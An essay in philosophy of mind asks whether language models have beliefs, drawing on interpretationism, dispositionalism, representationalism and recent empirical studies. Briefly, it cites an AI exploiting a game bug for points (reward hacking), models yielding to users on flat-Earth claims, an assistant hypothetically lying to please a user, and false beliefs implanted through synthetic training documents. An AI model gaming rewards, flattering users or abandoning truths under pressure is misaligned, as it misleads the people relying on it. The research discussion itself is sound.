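Actions have a similar problem, even for a perfectly rational agent. Suppose that taking an umbrella gains Ava 4 units of value if it rains and loses her 1 if it stays dry, compared with leaving it at home. She thinks there is a 0.25 chance of rain. Ben thinks the chance is 0.5, but for him the umbrella gains only 2 in the rain and loses 1.5 in the dry. The expected gain is the same for both:

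Ava: 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25

Ben: 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.25

Both take the umbrella, so this choice can't show us which of them thinks rain is more likely.

A bet may not reveal that Ava thinks the probability of rain is 0.25 and Ben thinks it is 0.5. Suppose we offer each of them a bet that pays £2 if it rains and costs £1 if it doesn't. If a pound is always worth one unit to both of them, Ava expects to lose 0.25 units and declines, while Ben expects to gain 0.5 and accepts. But if Ben values a pound at 0.5 units when it rains and 1.5 when it is dry, he also expects to lose 0.25 and declines.

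In general, we can multiply the probability of each state by some number and divide the value of every outcome in that state by the same number. The expected utilities stay the same, so the choices do too. To get from Ava to Ben, we use 2 for rain and ⅔ for dry weather. New evidence doesn't help us tell them apart either. If a forecast tripled the odds of rain for both, they would still agree on every choice.

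To learn Ben's beliefs from his bets, we have to assume something about his desires, such as that money is worth the same to him in any weather. That assumption is reasonable for people. For AI systems, we sometimes have other clues about desires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a language agent, a program that uses a language model to decide what to do, whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. Ascribing that desire to the agent seems natural, but we would be assuming that the agent adopted the goal it was given.

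### Is it a strange goal or bad planning?

Real agents make mistakes, so an interpreter can also explain what they do as a mistake. *Goal-directedness*, a forum post, gives the example of a wasp caught in a sugar-water trap. We would normally say the wasp wanted sugar and didn't foresee the danger, but the hypothesis that it wanted to end up in the trap fits its behaviour better.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general result about this. They represent an agent's goals by a reward function R, which gives a score to each action in each situation. A *planner* p turns a reward function into a policy π, which specifies what the agent does in every situation. The planner includes all of the agent's biases and errors. The interpreter knows the whole policy and has to find a planner and a reward function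 such that

p(R) = π

For any reward function we choose, some planner will produce the agent's policy π, because a planner could ignore the reward and produce π regardless. Observing the agent for longer can't help, since the interpreter already knows everything the agent would do.

Suppose that an assistant tidies folders and usually keeps the files people need, but sometimes deletes one. These are some of the pairs that fit its behaviour perfectly:

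| Reward function | Planner | Resulting interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High for keeping needed files | Mostly competent | It wants to keep needed files and sometimes makes mistakes |
| The same scores with the signs reversed | The same planner with its aim reversed | It wants to lose needed files and is very bad at it |
| Zero for everything | Ignores the reward and produces this behaviour | It wants nothing |
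| One for whatever it actually does, zero for anything else | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | It wants to do exactly what it does |

Choosing the simplest pair does little to rule out the last two pairs in the table or the reverse of a sensible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy. Constructing either of the last two pairs from the policy takes only a few more lines of code, so both are close to the simplest possible. Reversing a sensible pair adds only two minus signs to the program, which makes it very little longer.

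A sensible interpretation has to contain more information than a degenerate one because it must specify how irrational the agent is in each situation. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay, and more strongly for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes the sensible pair more complex than the degenerate ones, but they offer this as a conjecture. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which any chosen pair is short. Even without the conjecture, we can't use simplicity to determine whether the assistant wants to keep the files or lose them.

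### What else could settle the interpretation?

People routinely judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which they call *normative assumptions*. Interpretationists can reply that their theory always included these. The rationalization principle rules out the reversed pair, according to which the assistant nearly always does what is worst by its own standards. Elliott stresses that Lewis required agents to be only roughly rational, which allows occasional mistakes.

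The rationalization principle doesn't rule out the last two pairs. An assistant that wants to do exactly what it does always succeeds, and no action is better than any other for an assistant that wants nothing. To exclude such cases, Lewis later added "principles of humanity", which restrict what an agent can believe or want. As Elliott explains, they include a presumption against some basic desires, such as a craving for a saucer of mud. They also favour *natural* contents, which group things by genuine similarities. It would be unnatural, for example, to want a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case to want a life lasting an even number of weeks. A desire to perform each item on a list of one's own future actions seems just as unnatural.

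These assumptions work well for people but can mislead us about machines. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an AI system that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles instead of finishing the course. Someone who assumed that it wanted what a human racer wants would conclude that it was terrible at racing. Knowing that its training rewarded points suggests a better interpretation, that it wanted points, although the reward doesn't settle which goal a network learns. Lewis's interpreter would know what the training rewarded, since the physical facts include the system's history.

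Interpretationists can also accept that some questions have no answer. Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures with different numbers. The comparison suits one of his examples, in which "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles south of Rome and "is a city in Italy" applies to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities, so every sentence stays true or false as before. But Lewis refused to accept that two interpretations could fit all the constraints perfectly and still disagree about what Karl believes. If someone proved this could happen, he would conclude that a constraint was missing.

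Lewis's attitude seems right for the assistant and the museum. If the assistant made an honest mistake, it needs a newer leaflet, but if it lied to please the user, people should trust it less. Usually some further test would distinguish a lie from a mistake, so there is an answer, even if we don't know it yet. If no possible evidence could distinguish them, an interpretationist would have to say there is no fact about whether the assistant lied.

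### Applying this to chatbots

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied interpretationism to language models in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). They judge ascriptions of beliefs and desires by their accuracy, power and tractability. Roughly, an ascription is accurate if its predictions come true, and powerful if it makes specific predictions about many situations. "ChatGPT wants to produce text" is accurate but not powerful, since it fits any reply. An ascription is tractable if people can work out what it predicts. A list of ChatGPT's reply to every possible message would be accurate and powerful, but nobody could write or use it. The tractability requirement also counts against the unnatural reward function that lists everything an agent does.

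Critics object, as they do with the thermostat, that interpretationism ascribes minds too freely. In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita argues that saying a robot vacuum wants to survey a flat for dust doesn't describe what is going on, and that it suggests the vacuum has a psychology like that of living things. He prefers to describe AI systems in neutral terms, as relating queries to stored information and outputs.

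Interpretationists can accept that simple systems have attitudes. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) emphasise that their view allows this and doesn't require attitudes to involve consciousness or intelligence. So saying that a vacuum wants something need not imply that it has feelings. The objection still has force for anyone who thinks that belief requires more than predictable behaviour. Interpretationists could exclude many simple machines by requiring more power, but they would then need to say how much is enough, and why.

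### One number behind sixteen answers

Whether language models meet such a standard is partly an empirical question. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single degree of belief could predict many different answers from the same model. They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model used data from a US health survey to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify hidden enemies, and judged whether a given player was a werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

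For each case, they asked the model for 16 outputs in separate prompts. Three were reports of how likely the event was: a number, a choice from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice among ranges of probability. The other 13 were decisions. One was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The rest presented the same problem in three ways, with four versions of each. The model had to act if the probability was above a stated threshold, take or decline a bet, or weigh the costs of two kinds of error. A bet that gains r points if the event happens and loses one point otherwise is worth taking when the probability is above

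1 / (r + 1)

For example, a bet that wins 4 points or loses 1 has a threshold of 20%. A bet usually doesn't reveal what the bettor wants, so Smolin and Wilder tried to fix the model's desires by stating the payoffs. The model might still ignore the payoffs, so they also checked whether it did.

They supposed that the model had one degree of belief, z, between 0 and 1, in each case. The chance that it takes action j then depends on z as follows:

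logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z), with βⱼ > 0

The logit of a probability x is ln(x / (1 − x)), the logarithm of the odds. The number αⱼ helps determine where the model switches from one choice to the other, and βⱼ determines how sharply it switches. For example, if a model switches at z = 0.2 and βⱼ is 2, it takes the action about 16% of the time when z is 0.1, 50% of the time when z is 0.2, and about 94% of the time when z is 0.5. Because βⱼ is positive, a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. Without a restriction like this, a single number could encode almost any behaviour. A separate formula relates z to the numerical probability the model reports.

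After fitting these formulas on some cases, Smolin and Wilder inferred z in new cases from the three reports and used it to predict all 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the reports. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of outputs correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained about 60% to 90% of the variation in the outputs. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one, or a more flexible relationship between belief and action, made no detectable improvement.

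Smolin and Wilder then tried *zero-shot* predictions, which used no examples of the kind of prompt or domain they were predicting. They fitted the formula to two ways of presenting the decision and predicted the third, did the same with domains, or did both at once. For the most capable models, the predictions remained accurate, explaining roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. For weaker models, they were much worse than before. This is stronger evidence than the earlier test, because knowing only how a model answers one kind of prompt wouldn't be enough to make these predictions.

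The strongest models also came closest to following the stated payoffs. Weaker ones often switched decisions at different probabilities when the same problem appeared in a different form. For example, they often needed a higher probability to act when the decision was framed as a bet. Smolin and Wilder suggest that some of these models still have degrees of belief, but don't convert them consistently into numbers or decisions. For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

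### When the same model reasons differently

The single number could instead reflect differences between the patients, without any one state of the model behind all its answers. A patient who is old and diabetic should get a higher estimate on every prompt, even if the model works out each answer separately.

A branching test partly addresses this. Smolin and Wilder took 30 cases from each domain and had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate pieces of reasoning about each case. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece, which gave 750 answers per model in each domain. For a given case, about half of the variation in a model's answers came from which piece of reasoning it had written. In a further test with all 16 prompts, answers generally predicted other answers that followed the same piece of reasoning better than they predicted answers that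 followed a different piece. Differences between patients can't explain this, since the case was the same.

Answers given after different reasoning still predicted one another to some extent, so the copies of a model also have much in common. This is relevant to whether the beliefs belong to the model or to the individual conversation. It doesn't show what happens inside the network, because the shared reasoning is text that the model rereads before each answer.

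Smolin and Wilder conclude that belief is a useful concept for predicting capable models in problems like these. They acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. The problems were also narrow, since each involved a single decision about something with two possible answers. A short program that calculated a patient's risk and compared it with the stated threshold would pass much of the kidney disease test. An interpretationist might say that the program has a very limited belief, or that its behaviour isn't varied enough to count.

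Those who reject interpretationism need evidence beyond behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein look for internal representations as well as dispositions to act. Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), proposes interpreting both a system's mechanisms and its behaviour in terms of attitudes. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* questions how far such methods can establish that an inner state is a belief without supporting behavioural evidence. The two kinds of evidence can be combined. For example, altering the activations that seem to represent a patient's risk should change the system's reports, bets and screening decisions to match.

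## Belief as a pattern of dispositions, and what has the pattern

Smolin and Wilder could predict a model's bets from its reports, and vice versa. According to *dispositionalism*, belief consists in patterns of this kind, so to believe something is to be disposed to act, react and perhaps feel in certain ways. Dispositions concern what would happen in the right circumstances. A glass is fragile because it would break if somebody dropped it, even if nobody ever does. Similarly, an assistant could believe that a file is in the Reports folder while it works on something else, as long as it would look there if it needed the file. Interpretationists study much the same behaviour, but they define belief by how well someone could interpret that behaviour, and dispositionalists don't.

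### Narrow and broad accounts

Robert Stalnaker defined belief and desire together in *Inquiry* (1984). On his account, someone who desires P has a disposition to do things that would generally make P happen, provided that what they believe is true. Someone who believes P has a disposition to do things that would generally get them what they want, provided that P and the rest of their beliefs are true. Suppose the assistant wants to find the budget file and searches Reports. The search would succeed if the file were there, so it fits the belief that the file is in Reports. That belief can still be false, because the definition requires only that the search would tend to succeed if the belief were true.

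Stalnaker's account doesn't mention feelings. *AI Wellbeing* uses the name *narrow dispositionalism* for theories that mention only dispositions to behave and think, and argues that language agents can have beliefs and desires under these theories.

The definition has trouble with mathematics, because it implies that even a child who can't count believes that 2 + 2 = 4. Stalnaker thought of what someone believes as the set of possible situations in which it is true. Since 2 + 2 = 4 in every possible situation, anything a person does to satisfy their desires already suits a world in which 2 + 2 = 4. Stalnaker replied that the child is ignorant of something else, namely that the sentence "2 + 2 = 4" expresses a truth. On this view, when a model gets a sum wrong, its mistake is about what the symbols mean.

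In Eric Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), each belief has a stereotype, the cluster of dispositions that people associate with it. Someone who believes that a file is in the Reports folder would typically look for it there, say it's there if asked, infer that deleting the folder would delete the file, and feel surprised to find the folder empty. A believer doesn't need all of these dispositions. A secretive person might refuse to say where the file is, but the secrecy explains the silence, so the silence doesn't count against the belief.

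If language models feel nothing, they lack one part of the stereotype for belief. They could still have beliefs, since no single disposition is essential on Schwitzgebel's account. A system that did everything else a believer does would match most of the stereotype, and people could reasonably disagree about whether to call that belief.

### When the answers change with the wording

Suppose someone asks a model whether a museum opens on Mondays, and it says no. Someone else asks it what time to arrive for a Monday visit, and it suggests ten o'clock. It is hard to say whether the model believes the museum is closed on Mondays.

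Schwitzgebel would call this *in-between belief*. One of his examples is a man who slowly forgets an old acquaintance's surname. At first he recalls it easily, then only with effort, and eventually he can only pick it out of a list. The belief doesn't end at any particular moment, and for years it would be misleading to say either that he knows the name or that he doesn't. It is better to say what he can and can't do. Similarly, we can say that the model gets the opening days right when someone asks directly and wrong when the question assumes a visit, so that its users know to ask directly.

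Another possibility is that the model's beliefs are *fragmented*. David Lewis once thought that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He explained this by supposing that his beliefs were divided into fragments, each consistent, and that different ones guided him in different situations. Likewise, one fragment might guide the model's answers about opening hours and another might guide its travel plans.

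The fragment account predicts that the answers within each fragment will fit together, which the description "in-between" does not predict. A model that plans a Monday visit should also treat the museum's café as open that day and suggest buying a Monday ticket. If its travel advice is inconsistent, the model has no second fragment and its answers are just unreliable.

Fragments can also differ in what information they make available. Most people can confirm at once that "dreamt" ends in "mt", but struggle to think of an English word with that ending. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found something similar in GPT-4. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time.

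The model might also have just one view about Mondays and be going along with the person who asked. Michael Bratman distinguished believing something from *accepting* it for a purpose. Someone planning a building project may assume that the work will cost as much as the highest estimate, to avoid running out of money, but still be willing to bet that it will cost less. We can decide to accept something, and what we accept can change with our purposes, whereas belief is more stable and isn't a matter of choice.

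If the model accepted the Monday visit only to be helpful, it should drop the assumption when being helpful requires something else, such as checking the same itinerary for mistakes. If it then points out that the museum is closed, it probably believed that all along. But a fragmented model might also notice the conflict at this point, because the request brings its two fragments together. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know whether the information about Mondays was already affecting the model while it wrote the plan.

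### How stable are a model's beliefs?

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave eight models two questionnaires from human psychology. One asked whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. The other had 42 questions on subjects such as human nature and morality. Each model's answers to the first questionnaire varied little between attempts. Telling a model that it was an AI agent or a philosopher did not change those answers, and telling it that it was a tax accountant changed them only slightly. Answers to the longer questionnaire changed more, especially when the model was told that it was an accountant who helps clients evade tax. A 171-word prompt about mindfulness and compassion shifted more than half of the positions on the longer questionnaire.

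These results suggest that some stated beliefs are fairly stable, but the results cover only answers to fixed questions. A model can answer one question the same way every time without using the answer for anything else.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in language models and used more demanding tests to measure how deeply the models believed them. A model that deeply believes a claim should use it in answers that depend on it only indirectly, such as rough numerical estimates. The model should also stick to the claim when someone challenges it or asks the model to scrutinise its own view. Finally, a probe that detects truth and falsehood from the model's activations should give similar results for the claim and for the model's other knowledge.

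Stating the false fact in a prompt didn't produce deep belief by these standards, and neither did directly editing small parts of the weights. Slocum and colleagues often succeeded by having a language model write many documents consistent with the false fact, then training the target model on them. The new claims then behaved much like things the model had learned in the ordinary way. But claims that contradicted basic knowledge about the world remained fragile, and probes could distinguish them from genuine knowledge.

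For a dispositionalist, the most important of these tests is whether the model uses the claim in answers that the documents didn't supply. A model that had only memorised a sentence could repeat it but would fail on the estimates. Dispositionalism can also explain the exceptions. A false claim about gravity, for example, conflicts with many of the model's other answers about planets, bridges and falling objects, and training on documents about gravity probably leaves much of that older pattern in place.

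### Yielding under pressure

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested whether models would hold on to what they already knew. They chose five propositions: that the Earth is round, that the Moon landings happened, that evolution is true, that 2 + 2 = 4, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. Giving up any of the first four would mean giving up many other beliefs too. They included the fifth as a well-known fact on which much less depends.

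They tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, and eight successors in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. In each conversation, the model first rejected a false claim, such as that the Earth is flat. The researchers then pressed it by appealing to trust and friendship, questioning whether it could know anything, exploiting its earlier concessions or criticising its way of arguing. They offered no evidence about the claim itself. A model yielded if it endorsed the false claim or explicitly suspended judgment. Admitting uncertainty while still affirming the truth did not count as yielding.

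Every model yielded in some conversation. Social pressure was enough to make the October models yield, typically within three to eight turns. Some of the February models resisted social pressure, rejected the premises the researchers wanted them to accept, and refused to continue rather than give way. These models yielded only to longer and more philosophical challenges.

The study shows that yielding happens but not how often, because Sokol and colleagues ran each test five times and counted it as failed if any run failed. They also didn't put people through the same conversations.

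The models may have believed these things even though they gave them up. Someone who is certain that the Earth is round would say that an argument against it must be wrong somewhere, even if they couldn't find the mistake. None of the models responded this way when it yielded, but this is evidence only about whether the beliefs are *core beliefs*, which organise many others and so get special protection. People give up plenty of ordinary beliefs easily. If a friend tells me that he has moved to another city, I change my mind at once, but I did believe that he lived in the old one.

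The models might instead have weak beliefs, meaning either that they have little confidence in them or that their confidence lacks resilience and changes easily in response to new evidence or arguments. Suppose two people both think that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, one after seeing 500 heads in a thousand tosses and the other without ever having seen it tossed. If it then lands heads ten times in a row, a standard rule for updating takes the first person's estimate to about 50.5% and the second's to about 92%. They were equally confident at the start, but the first person's estimate was far more resilient. The models rejected the false claims in strong terms and gave good reasons, so they did not seem to lack confidence. They may have lacked resilience, particularly against arguments that they couldn't know anything at all.

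Or the models may have said things they didn't believe. Sokol and colleagues told them not to pretend and excluded openly hypothetical replies, but they acknowledge that a model could go along with the user without saying so. Similarly, a philosophy student who can't answer a sceptic may agree in a seminar that nobody knows whether buses exist, but still rely on a bus to get home.

Stalnaker's definition suggests that we could find out by seeing what a model does next. After it has agreed that the Earth is flat, we could ask it to plan a flight from Sydney to Santiago, or to work out when the sun sets in two distant cities. If it uses a round Earth, its agreement was only verbal. In one conversation, GPT-4o elaborated on the flat Earth, describing ships that grow smaller without dipping below the horizon. That shows some consistency, but a novelist could write the same description without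 believing it.

Slocum and colleagues' results also suggest that many of the models were just going along. They found that even training on many documents could not firmly implant claims that contradict basic knowledge, so it would be surprising if a few turns of conversation could. This evidence is only indirect, though, because the two studies used different models.

### What has the dispositions?

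Each of the five runs was a new conversation, and the model began each one by rejecting the false claim. Even after one conversation had ended with the model agreeing that the Earth is flat, its weights still disposed it to say in a new one that the Earth is round. Whether any belief changed depends on what we take the believer to be.

Consider two conversations with the same assistant. Halfway through the first, the provider switches to a different model, as some services do for harder questions. In the second, the model stays the same but gradually takes on a different persona. The main proposals give different counts of the believers:

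| What the believer is | How many there are | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 2 | There are two sets of weights |
| The physical machine | One for each machine involved | Each machine may also serve other conversations |
| The model as it runs in one conversation (a *virtual instance*) | 3 | The switch starts a new one, but the change of persona doesn't |
| The linked sequence of model runs in one conversation (a *thread*) | 2 | Neither change breaks the sequence |
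| One persona within a virtual instance | 4 | Each change starts a new one |
| One persona, wherever a given model adopts it | 3 | The first model's original persona appears in both conversations |

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers favours the thread. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* that he rejects the model partly because it doesn't change during a conversation, and partly because it behaves so differently across conversations. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) had made the related point that the model starts with no particular set of beliefs, because its training text comes from many people who disagree, and that the context narrows down which author's beliefs it should express. Machines are no better as candidates, since one conversation can move between data centres while each machine handles many conversations at once. In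 a thread, each run of the model receives the conversation so far, which links it to the previous run much as memory would.

Jonathan Birch thinks this link is far too weak. If one reply is generated in Vancouver and the next in Virginia, with only a transcript passing between them, he sees only the illusion of a lasting companion or assistant. He compares it to seeing a new doctor at every appointment, each of whom has read the previous doctor's notes but is still a different person. Birch allows that a single step of processing might have mental states of its own.

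Beckmann and Butlin reply that far more than the transcript connects the steps. When a model processes a token, its attention mechanism stores some numbers that hold information and others that work like an index. While processing later tokens, the model looks up the relevant entries and uses them. Beckmann and Butlin call these links *attention streams*. In Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than the leading ones, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on

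8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier tokens = 64,000 streams

and each stream carries 128 numbers.

Some of this information resembles a plan. Researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." Before Claude began the next line, its activations represented "rabbit", and the line ended with "a starving rabbit". If another model had taken over after the words "His hunger", it would have received those words but not the plan, and might have ended the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that switching models replaces one mind with another, so they prefer the virtual instance to the thread.

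They show that a running conversation contains much more than its visible text. But when a conversation moves to another machine with the same model, that machine usually rebuilds the stored numbers by rereading the transcript. It gets almost the same numbers, including those that encode the plan to write "rabbit". So the transcript and the weights together determine what the attention streams carry. This still weakens Birch's comparison, because two different doctors don't have identical brains. If the second doctor were an exact duplicate of the first, with the same memories, it would be much less obvious that the patient was seeing someone new.

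Facts about attention can't settle whether a rebuilt state belongs to the same believer, because that is a question about personal identity. Dispositionalists can say what the assistant believes in each half of the conversation without answering it. The assistant would do the same things after the move as before it, so it has the same beliefs.

### Is the character only playing a role?

Even if something lasts through the conversation, it may only be a character the model is playing. An actor playing Macbeth doesn't believe he has murdered a king, and neither does anyone else on the stage.

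Keeling and Street (2026) take this objection seriously in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. They imagine two friends, Roberta and Callum, playing Dungeons and Dragons. Roberta plays a ruthless queen. Callum could predict the game by ascribing beliefs and desires to the queen, but he does better to ascribe them to Roberta, who knows what the queen is like and wants to keep the game going. Doing so also explains what happens when the friends stop to argue about the rules, so there is no need to posit separate minds for the characters.

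Keeling and Street argue that a chatbot has no Roberta behind it, partly because several models may contribute to one character. They also cite early evidence that, outside user-assistant conversations, fully trained models produce text much like that of models trained only to predict text. This evidence also suggests that ascribing beliefs and desires doesn't help to explain that text. They conclude that any beliefs and desires that explain the character's replies must be the character's own. They think the character exists in the conversation, not inside a model, and can therefore survive a change of model. They compare it to the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a role that several men fill in turn.

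The character also isn't just in the user's imagination. Two people who tried separately to predict what a chatbot would do next could test their guesses against its replies, and would tend to reach similar views of it. They would have no reason to agree about Wilson, the volleyball that Tom Hanks's character befriends in *Cast Away*.

As Keeling and Street say, their case depends on interpretationism, so it won't persuade anyone who thinks that belief requires a particular inner structure. They also concede that some roles are too shallow to count. For example, if a user tells a model that it is a pirate and the model starts saying "Arr", the instruction explains this well enough.

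Beckmann and Butlin report that an assistant playing Voldemort at a user's request still refuses harmful requests, but no longer does so when researchers induce the character more deeply. In the first case, the assistant is an agent playing Voldemort, because its own values explain the refusal better than Voldemort's do. The role-play objection therefore seems right about Voldemort but wrong about the assistant, unless someone can find another agent that is playing the assistant.

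Beckmann and Butlin use "persona" only for these deeper characters, which have stable traits and recur across contexts. Narrow training can even bring out an unintended, broadly malicious persona. There is also evidence that personas correspond to something inside the network. Christina Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 characters and averaged the activations for each character. In one model, four dimensions captured 70% of the variation between characters. The most important dimension ran from the usual assistant to figures such as ghosts and demons.

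Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had come to describe itself as conscious. They edited only the numbers it had stored while writing its earlier replies, moving them towards the assistant's end of that dimension. They then asked it ten times who it was. The edited model always said it was a language model, while the unedited one always called itself a "ghost in the machine". This is a preliminary result from one model, but it suggests that a persona lasts partly because the model draws on its own earlier states.

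A new persona isn't necessarily a new believer. Phineas Gage's character changed drastically after an iron rod went through his brain in 1848, but he kept his memories, and people generally regard him as the same man. A new persona also keeps access to everything said earlier in the conversation, so if the user has mentioned that the file is in Archive, the new persona can still find it there. Values seem to belong to the persona more than such beliefs do. *The Artificial Self* argues that there are several coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI's identity, including around the instance, the model or the persona. We may not need to use the same boundary for every attitude.

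### Contradictions between conversations

If a model is told in only one of two conversations that the budget file has moved, the model as a whole seems to contradict itself, but each conversation is consistent. A commenter on the blog pauldfr suspects that much talk of personas and role play comes from a misguided search for a single set of beliefs held by the whole model.

People who think that a persona is one mind across many conversations have to accept that it can have contradictory beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin compare such a persona to a person who believes different things at different times because of different experiences. But a person who learns that a file has moved will usually look in the new place from then on, while two separate conversations could go on searching different folders indefinitely.

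We can remove any contradiction by choosing a narrow enough believer. Suppose a program answers every question by tossing a coin. It says that the museum is open, then that it is closed. If we count a new believer for each answer, every believer is consistent. But these beliefs don't help us predict what the program will say next, because, as with Dennett's lectern, we chose them to fit what we already knew.

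Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, comes close to this extreme. He suggests that if threads exist at all, they last for a single token, since a provider could in principle switch models at every token and still get a coherent reply. But a belief should be able to guide a series of actions, such as searching a folder, which takes more than one token. Congdon also objects that a single prompt to play a villain can reverse a model's apparent beliefs, which would make them context-dependent predictions rather than a psychological state. This exaggerates how much changes, since a model playing a villain who wants to steal the budget file still needs to know which folder it is in. Research that Beckmann and Butlin cite found that models playing historical figures mostly kept their internal representations of what is true, though another study they cite found that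 such representations can vary with the persona.

Positing a narrower believer is justified if there is a reason for the boundary other than the contradiction. The reason could be that two conversations received different information, that the system switched to different weights, or that a persona's activations shifted measurably. The narrower believer should also be reasonably consistent about other matters within that boundary. The model that answers that the museum is closed but also plans a Monday visit may not meet these conditions. If it gives both answers in one conversation, from the same persona and with the same information, it is better to call its belief fragmented or in-between than to count two believers.

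The same standard applies to the models that were persuaded to stop saying the Earth is round. Treating each conversation as a separate believer explains why a model rejects the flat Earth again in a new conversation, but each believer that yielded still gave up a true claim without any evidence against it. One possible explanation is that a new persona took over when the model yielded. Researchers could check this by tracking the model's activations through the conversation. If they found no shift at that point, that would mean the same believer had changed its answer.

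## Belief as an inner representation

Dispositionalists can say what a model believes without knowing what happens inside it. Jerry Fodor thought this left out what matters most, the inner state that causes the behavior. Suppose an assistant says that the budget file is in Reports, searches there, and warns the user not to delete the folder. Fodor would expect a single inner state to cause all three. On his view, called *representationalism*, to believe that p is to have an inner representation with the content p that plays the causal role of a belief.

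The state's causal role makes it a belief rather than a desire or a guess. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that, for Fodor, a representation must influence behaviour in ways that match ordinary psychology. If the assistant wants to find the file, its belief that the file is in Reports should lead it to search there. If it also believes that Reports is on the old laptop, it should conclude that the file is on that laptop.

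Fodor also thought that these representations have parts and a structure, as sentences do, but a representationalist can reject that claim. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a mouse's inner map of its surroundings, which can be right or wrong without being much like a sentence. Either way, representationalism implies that Block's lookup table has no belief about the file's location, because no single state in the table represents that location.

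### Beliefs that nobody has stored

People believe far more than they could store. Almost everyone believes that giraffes can't drive buses, though few have ever thought about it. Anyone who believes that p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, so a system may have infinitely many beliefs.

Representationalists distinguish *explicit* beliefs, for which the system has a representation with that content, from *implicit* ones, for which it doesn't. Most implicit beliefs are *readily derivable*, meaning that the believer could quickly work them out from explicit ones. Dennett described a case in which the designer of one chess program criticised a rival program for thinking that it should get its queen out early. The rival program's habit came from many other rules acting together. It had no rule about getting its queen out early and could not have derived one from anything it stored.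 A strict representationalist would say that the program had the habit but did not believe that it should get its queen out early.

In a neural network, the weights could hold beliefs that persist when not in use, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and the activations could hold whatever the model is judging at the moment. If the user says that the file is now in Archive, only the activations can represent this, because the conversation doesn't change the weights. A belief that the model could readily derive is in neither place until something prompts the model to work it out. For example, researchers found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas, its activations represented Texas and then Austin, combining two facts it had stored separately. There is no precise limit on how quickly a model must reach a conclusion to count as already believing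 it, but a model that needs hours of written reasoning to prove a theorem has discovered the theorem rather than believed it all along.

It is less clear that the weights hold explicit beliefs. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues found a middle layer that mattered most when the model GPT-J recalled that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They changed that layer so that the model said "Rome". The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, as someone who believed it was there would. But given the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not name the Eiffel Tower. They seem to have changed a one-way link from the tower to a city, which is less than a belief about where the tower is.

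The philosopher Grace Helton has argued that people believe only what they are able to give up when they get strong evidence against it. By that standard, a model's fixed weights don't hold beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model could still have beliefs in its activations, since these change as it reads new evidence.

### Four conditions

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) turns this approach into conditions that researchers can test. Paying people for accurate forecasts can reveal what they really think, but a model can't collect the money and may not care about it. Researchers can, however, read and alter every one of a model's activations. Herrmann and Levinstein propose searching these activations for a state that marks claims as true or false and that the model uses to produce its output.

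| Condition | What it requires | A state that would fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It marks claims correctly where the model should know the answer | It marks half of all simple claims about capital cities wrongly |
| Coherence | Its marks fit together logically and don't depend on wording | It marks "The cup is to the right of the dog" as true and "The dog is to the left of the cup" as false |
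| Uniformity | It works in the same way for every subject | It marks claims about numbers but not claims about cities |
| Use | The model relies on it to produce its output | Researchers switch its mark on "Umbrellas keep people dry" to false, and the model recommends an umbrella exactly as before |

A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, even though beliefs can be false, because true beliefs should help to explain why models succeed at so much. They considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the training data, but reasonableness is generally much harder to test than truth. Once researchers have used easy questions to identify the state, they can use it to look for false beliefs on harder ones.

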